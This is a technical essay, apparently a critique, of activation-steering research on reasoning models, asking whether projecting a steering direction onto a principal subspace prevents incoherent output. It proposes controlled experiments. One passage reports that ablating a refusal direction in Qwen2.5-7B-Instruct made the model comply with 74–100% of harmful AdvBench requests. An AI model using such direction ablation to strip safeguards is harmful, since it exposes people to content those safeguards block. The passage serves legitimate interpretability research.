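The sweep is better evidence that a component's variance is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour, since the component with the most variance had no measurable effect on its own. Even this is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues used a single strength and don't report coherence for the sweep. When they varied the strength of the full vector at other layers, the rate of coherent harmful answers fell from 37.4% at α = 2.5 to 12.8% at α = 3, as most of the text stopped making sense. Some of the low-rank vectors may also have produced incoherent text. Measuring what truncation loses would require projecting the mean difference itself at each k and finding the best strength for each projected vector.

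## Does the discarded component cause the collapse?

The discarded component could be what breaks the text at high steering strength, whether or not it is noise. The main evidence is a single comparison by Huang and colleagues. When they steered R1-7B with the unprojected direction, its responses grew longer again beyond α = 1.5, whereas they report a sustained reduction in length with the projected one. But ablating a direction at every layer can fail for reasons unrelated to the principal subspace, and some of these failures would produce the same symptoms.

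### Above α = 1, ablation reverses the component

At α = 1.5, each token's component along the direction has already changed sign, so a value of 4 becomes −2.

This doesn't necessarily make responses longer. If positive values go with overthinking, −2 should make the model even more concise. But a token whose component starts at −4 ends up at 2. If concise reasoning has negative components and redundant reasoning has positive ones, ablation above α = 1 reverses their signs. That could lengthen responses, since steering towards overthinking made R1-7B hesitate and recheck its work.

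If redundant and concise reasoning both have positive components, say 12 and 4, these become −6 and −2, and no token ends up on the overthinking side. The definition of r guarantees only that the redundant average is higher than the concise one, so zero may not lie between them. Huang and colleagues could settle this by reporting the two averages.

The best reply is that the projected direction also reverses sign at α = 1, so if it causes no rebound, reversal can't be the explanation. This argument holds only if the projected curve extends well beyond α = 1. Huang and colleagues plot both directions in the same graph, but they don't state the highest strength they tried with the projected one. The results they discuss for it in R1-7B run from α = 0.1 to 0.5, where nothing has changed sign, so a steady reduction over that range is no evidence against reversal.

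Even a longer curve might not be conclusive, because projection can move the zero point. The average activation may have a large component along the discarded part of r, which adds roughly the same amount to rᵀh at every token. Projection removes that amount, and the two kinds of reasoning could then end up on the same side of zero. In that case the discarded component would contribute to the rebound, but not by pushing activations into unfamiliar territory. To test this, one could ablate towards the concise average c instead of towards zero:

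h' = h − α r(rᵀh − c).

### The same ablation at every layer

Ablation compounds across layers, so even α = 0.3 would leave only about 0.00005 of an early component after 28 layers, ignoring anything the layers themselves write along the direction.

Raising α further may therefore change surprisingly little. Suppose again that each layer writes the same amount w along r. The table shows how far ablation has moved the stream from its unsteered value:

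| After layer | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5w | 1.5w |
| 5 | 4.0w | 5.3w |
| 28 | 27.0w | 28.3w |

The part of this shift outside the principal subspace is ‖r_other‖ times as large as the whole shift. At the last layer, it is only 5% larger at α = 1.5 than at α = 0.5. This would explain why the shortening effect levels off, without the need for interference, but it makes the rebound harder to explain. If the size of the disturbance caused the harm, most of the harm should already appear at α = 0.5.

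Something else must change between these strengths. The shift at the first layer triples, and the component changes sign. Huang and colleagues can reply that a larger shift early on could have a large effect by the end, but this depends on the unmeasured amplification in their Theorem 4.2.

Their more direct reply is that manifold steering also ablates at every layer, yet it left R1-7B's accuracy on MATH500 intact at α = 0.3. Repeating the ablation across layers is therefore not enough to cause damage, so the direction must matter. This argument is convincing for moderate strengths, although projected directions from other layers did lower accuracy.

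Above α = 2, each ablation makes the component larger, because 1 − α is below −1. At α = 2.5, the component grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, or about 85,000 over 28 layers. Along any direction where activations have a nonzero component, including a projected one, that component would eventually dominate the residual stream. If the string of zeros that Huang and colleagues report came from an α above 2, this growth is enough to explain it.

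### A subspace from one layer

Since r̂ comes from a subspace fitted near the end of the network, it may lie outside the principal subspaces of other layers. If another layer's ten-dimensional subspace were unrelated to this one, it would contain only about 0.3% of the squared length of r̂.

This fits poorly with the interference account. If r̂ lies mostly outside the principal subspace at many layers, then manifold steering itself pushes activations out of the subspace at those layers, yet it works well at the chosen strengths.

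However, the subspaces are probably related, since every layer adds to the same stream. Where they differ, ablation limits the damage because it subtracts a multiple of the existing component. If activations at an early layer have almost no component along r̂, ablation changes almost nothing. This protection fails if the average activation at that layer has a large component along r̂, because ablation, unlike PCA, doesn't subtract the average first.

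Huang and colleagues could easily compute the share of r̂ inside each layer's own subspace from the examples they already have. They could also fit a subspace at each layer and project the direction onto each one separately. If interference causes the collapse, this version should tolerate higher strengths than the original.

### What normalisation does to a large push

In the usual form of normalisation, RMSNorm, each layer reads

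√d · h/‖h‖,

with each coordinate then multiplied by a learned constant. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that the length of h drops out, so both adding a vector and ablating a direction amount to rotating the activation.

Suppose steering adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and equally long. The sum is √2 times as long as the original activation, so normalisation shrinks the original content by a factor of √2. If the added vector is three times as long as the activation, the factor is √10, or about 3.2. The shrinkage is the same whether the vector lies inside or outside the principal subspace. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes the same effect in video models, where one extremely large coordinate reduces the share left for all the others.

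In the limit, the model loses sight of its prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the final scores of a steered model as

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α))Wᵀ,

where LN is the normalisation, R(α) collects the changes that steering causes in later layers, and W turns the result into a score for each token. Since the later layers read normalised inputs, R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. For large positive α, the scores therefore approach LN(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt or on anything the model has written. This holds for any steering vector that isn't zero.

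A model in this state draws every token from the same distribution, so repetition is almost inevitable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models and found that the error in predicting ordinary text rose with steering strength and then levelled off, as the formula implies. With a vector for joy at α = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". In some other cases, the most likely token was a punctuation mark and the output degenerated.

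The levelling-off also weakens the evidence from Xu and colleagues, because their formula for declining reliability flattens at high steering strengths too. Their curves fit the data well, but normalisation could produce a similar shape with no manifold involved.

### How steering can reverse without a manifold

The intended effect can also peak and fade simply because tokens compete for probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model without normalisation, in which each token's score changes in proportion to α. Most tokens associated with the target concept first become more likely, then less likely as the few whose scores rise fastest take up most of the probability.

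Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 1 + 2α and −1 + 3α, where α is the steering strength. The second token's probability rises from 5% at α = 0 to 42% at α = 2, then falls to 12% at α = 4 and 2% at α = 6. If the second token closed the think block and the third were a digit, moderate steering would end the reasoning early and strong steering would produce endless digits. This example is hypothetical, but Sheng and colleagues found that steering for shorter reasoning raises the score of the token that closes the think block. Recording the most likely tokens at each strength would show whether something like this happens in R1-7B.

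### Size explains less about ablation

Normalisation is a good explanation for collapse under strong additive steering. It doesn't fit the rebound that Huang and colleagues found, because they used ablation, which never makes an activation longer when α is between 0 and 2. If half of the activation's squared length lies along r, ablation with α = 1 shortens it by a factor of √2, and normalisation then makes the rest of the content √2 times larger. At α = 1.5 the factor is only 1.26. Any harm from this rescaling should therefore be greatest at α = 1 and decline as α approaches the rebound. Above α = 2 the activation gets longer, and repeated ablation could bring it to the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe.

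Normalisation can still affect how well a direction works at a given layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek used to make R1-7B. A vector inserted after layer 24 worked less well than one at the next layer, but inserting the vector just after layer 25's first normalisation closed the gap. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that changes in length also build up across layers, which makes the effect of a given steering strength hard to predict.

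Restoring the original length after steering did not help. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at a single layer. At their strongest setting, they rotated every activation until its cosine with the steering direction was 0.7, which is close to the result of adding a steering vector perpendicular to the activation and equal to it in length. At that same angle, making the activation 20% longer than its original length, rather than restoring that length, lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

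They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. But the next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same vector at either length. The benefit must arise after that, perhaps because each later layer's output changes the direction of a longer residual stream less.

### Which directions do more harm at equal size?

Another experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva comes closest to testing the causal claim. They fixed the length of the steered activation and its cosine with the steering direction, then turned the rest of the activation towards some other direction, so every disturbance was equally large and the steering equally strong.

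Random directions raised perplexity the least and principal components raised it the most, with directions for other concepts in between. A random direction lies almost entirely outside any small principal subspace, so if harm came mainly from leaving the subspace, the order should have been reversed.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every direction outside the subspace is dangerous, but the perplexity measurements can't distinguish a breakdown from a change of subject. Principal components carry much of the model's information about its context, so disturbing them might lead the model to write fluently about something else. That would also raise its perplexity on a fixed text, such as the Wikipedia passages used in the measurements.

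The discarded component may also do more damage than a random direction. The sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues identified had little overlap with the principal components of general text. When they steered with the sharp part alone at α = 5 in their refusal test, 70–100% of the output was incoherent. Rescaling had made that part much larger than it is in an ordinary steering vector, but the result still shows that some directions, probably mostly outside the principal subspace, can make text incoherent. A narrower version of the interference account, in which a few such directions do the damage, fits both experiments.

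Wurgaft and colleagues also found that steering along a straight line produced unnatural outputs, while steering along a fitted curve did not. This supports a link between leaving a curved manifold and producing bad text. However, their straight lines can leave the curve while staying inside a flat subspace, in which case projecting onto that subspace would not prevent the problem.

### The comparisons that isolate projection

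Showing that projection helps requires comparing r with r̂ while keeping everything else the same. The main results table by Huang and colleagues lacks this comparison because it has no row for r, the unprojected direction, at its own best strength. That row would be the most useful addition to the paper, because moderate ablation along r also shortened responses and might have done so with little loss of accuracy.

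Only two of Huang and colleagues' experiments compare the steering directions themselves, before and after projection. One is the MATH500 sweep, for which they discuss only the effect on length. The sweep compares the two directions at equal α, although the same α steers more strongly after projection.

The other concerns refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unprojected direction got the model to comply with 74% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, compared with 100% for the projected one, and a manual check found all the responses valid. But the paper gives α = 2 for the unprojected direction and no strength for the projected one. At α = 2, ablation reverses the activation's component along the direction, and a second ablation reverses it back, apart from whatever the layer in between added. This may be an unusually poor setting for the unprojected direction, which might have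 done better at α = 1, where ablation removes the component completely.

The nearest independent comparison, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, gave mixed results for principal components and didn't involve long reasoning.

### The missing experiment

The first step would be to steer R1-7B on MATH500 with five directions:

- the original direction r
- the kept part, r̂
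- the discarded part, rescaled to length 1
- a random vector of length 1
- a projection of r onto a random subspace, also rescaled.

The last of these needs some care. A random ten-dimensional subspace would keep only about 0.3% of the squared length of r, so the result would have a cosine of about 0.05 with r and be little different from a random vector. A fairer control would be

‖Pr‖ r + √(1 − ‖Pr‖²) q,

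where q is a random unit vector perpendicular to r. This has the same cosine with r as the kept part does. If it works as well as r̂, the principal subspace has no special value.

Directions that shorten the reasoning should be compared at strengths that shorten it equally, for example by 30%. The discarded component and the random vector may not shorten it at all, so their damage can only be compared when they move the activations equally far. Ablation is unsuitable for this because an activation has very little component along a random direction, so removing that component would change almost nothing. Adding a vector scaled in proportion to each activation's length would move the activation the same distance whichever direction is tested.

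The second step would keep the intended effect fixed and add a disturbance to it:

h' = h − α(r̂ᵀh)(r̂ + tu).

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to r̂, and t sets the size of the disturbance. With t = 0 this is manifold steering. If u is the discarded part and t = ‖r_other‖/‖Pr‖, it restores the proportions of the original direction. Since u is perpendicular to r̂, each ablation removes the same share of the component along r̂ whatever u is. The explanations then predict different results as t increases:

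| Disturbance u | Unfamiliar directions are harmful | Size is harmful | A few sensitive directions are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| discarded part of r | more loops | more loops | more loops |
| random, outside the subspace | more loops | more loops | little change |
| random, inside the subspace | little change | more loops | little change |

If the discarded component made little difference, the advantage of manifold steering would have to come from something else, such as its greater effective strength or a shift in the zero point.

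The experiment should test each direction at strengths on both sides of α = 1, to detect sign reversal, and once at a single layer instead of all layers, to measure the effect of repeating the intervention. It should also include an unsteered run for comparing loop rates and accuracy. With one response to each of the 500 problems, a loop rate of 10% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points between two directions would be fairly clear. The experiment would need several random directions, because a single one might happen to be unusually harmful.

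These experiments would take little compute. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, an unsteered run on MATH500 takes about 15 minutes, or roughly an hour if every response loops to the token cap. Thirty runs would take at most about 31 hours on the same hardware.
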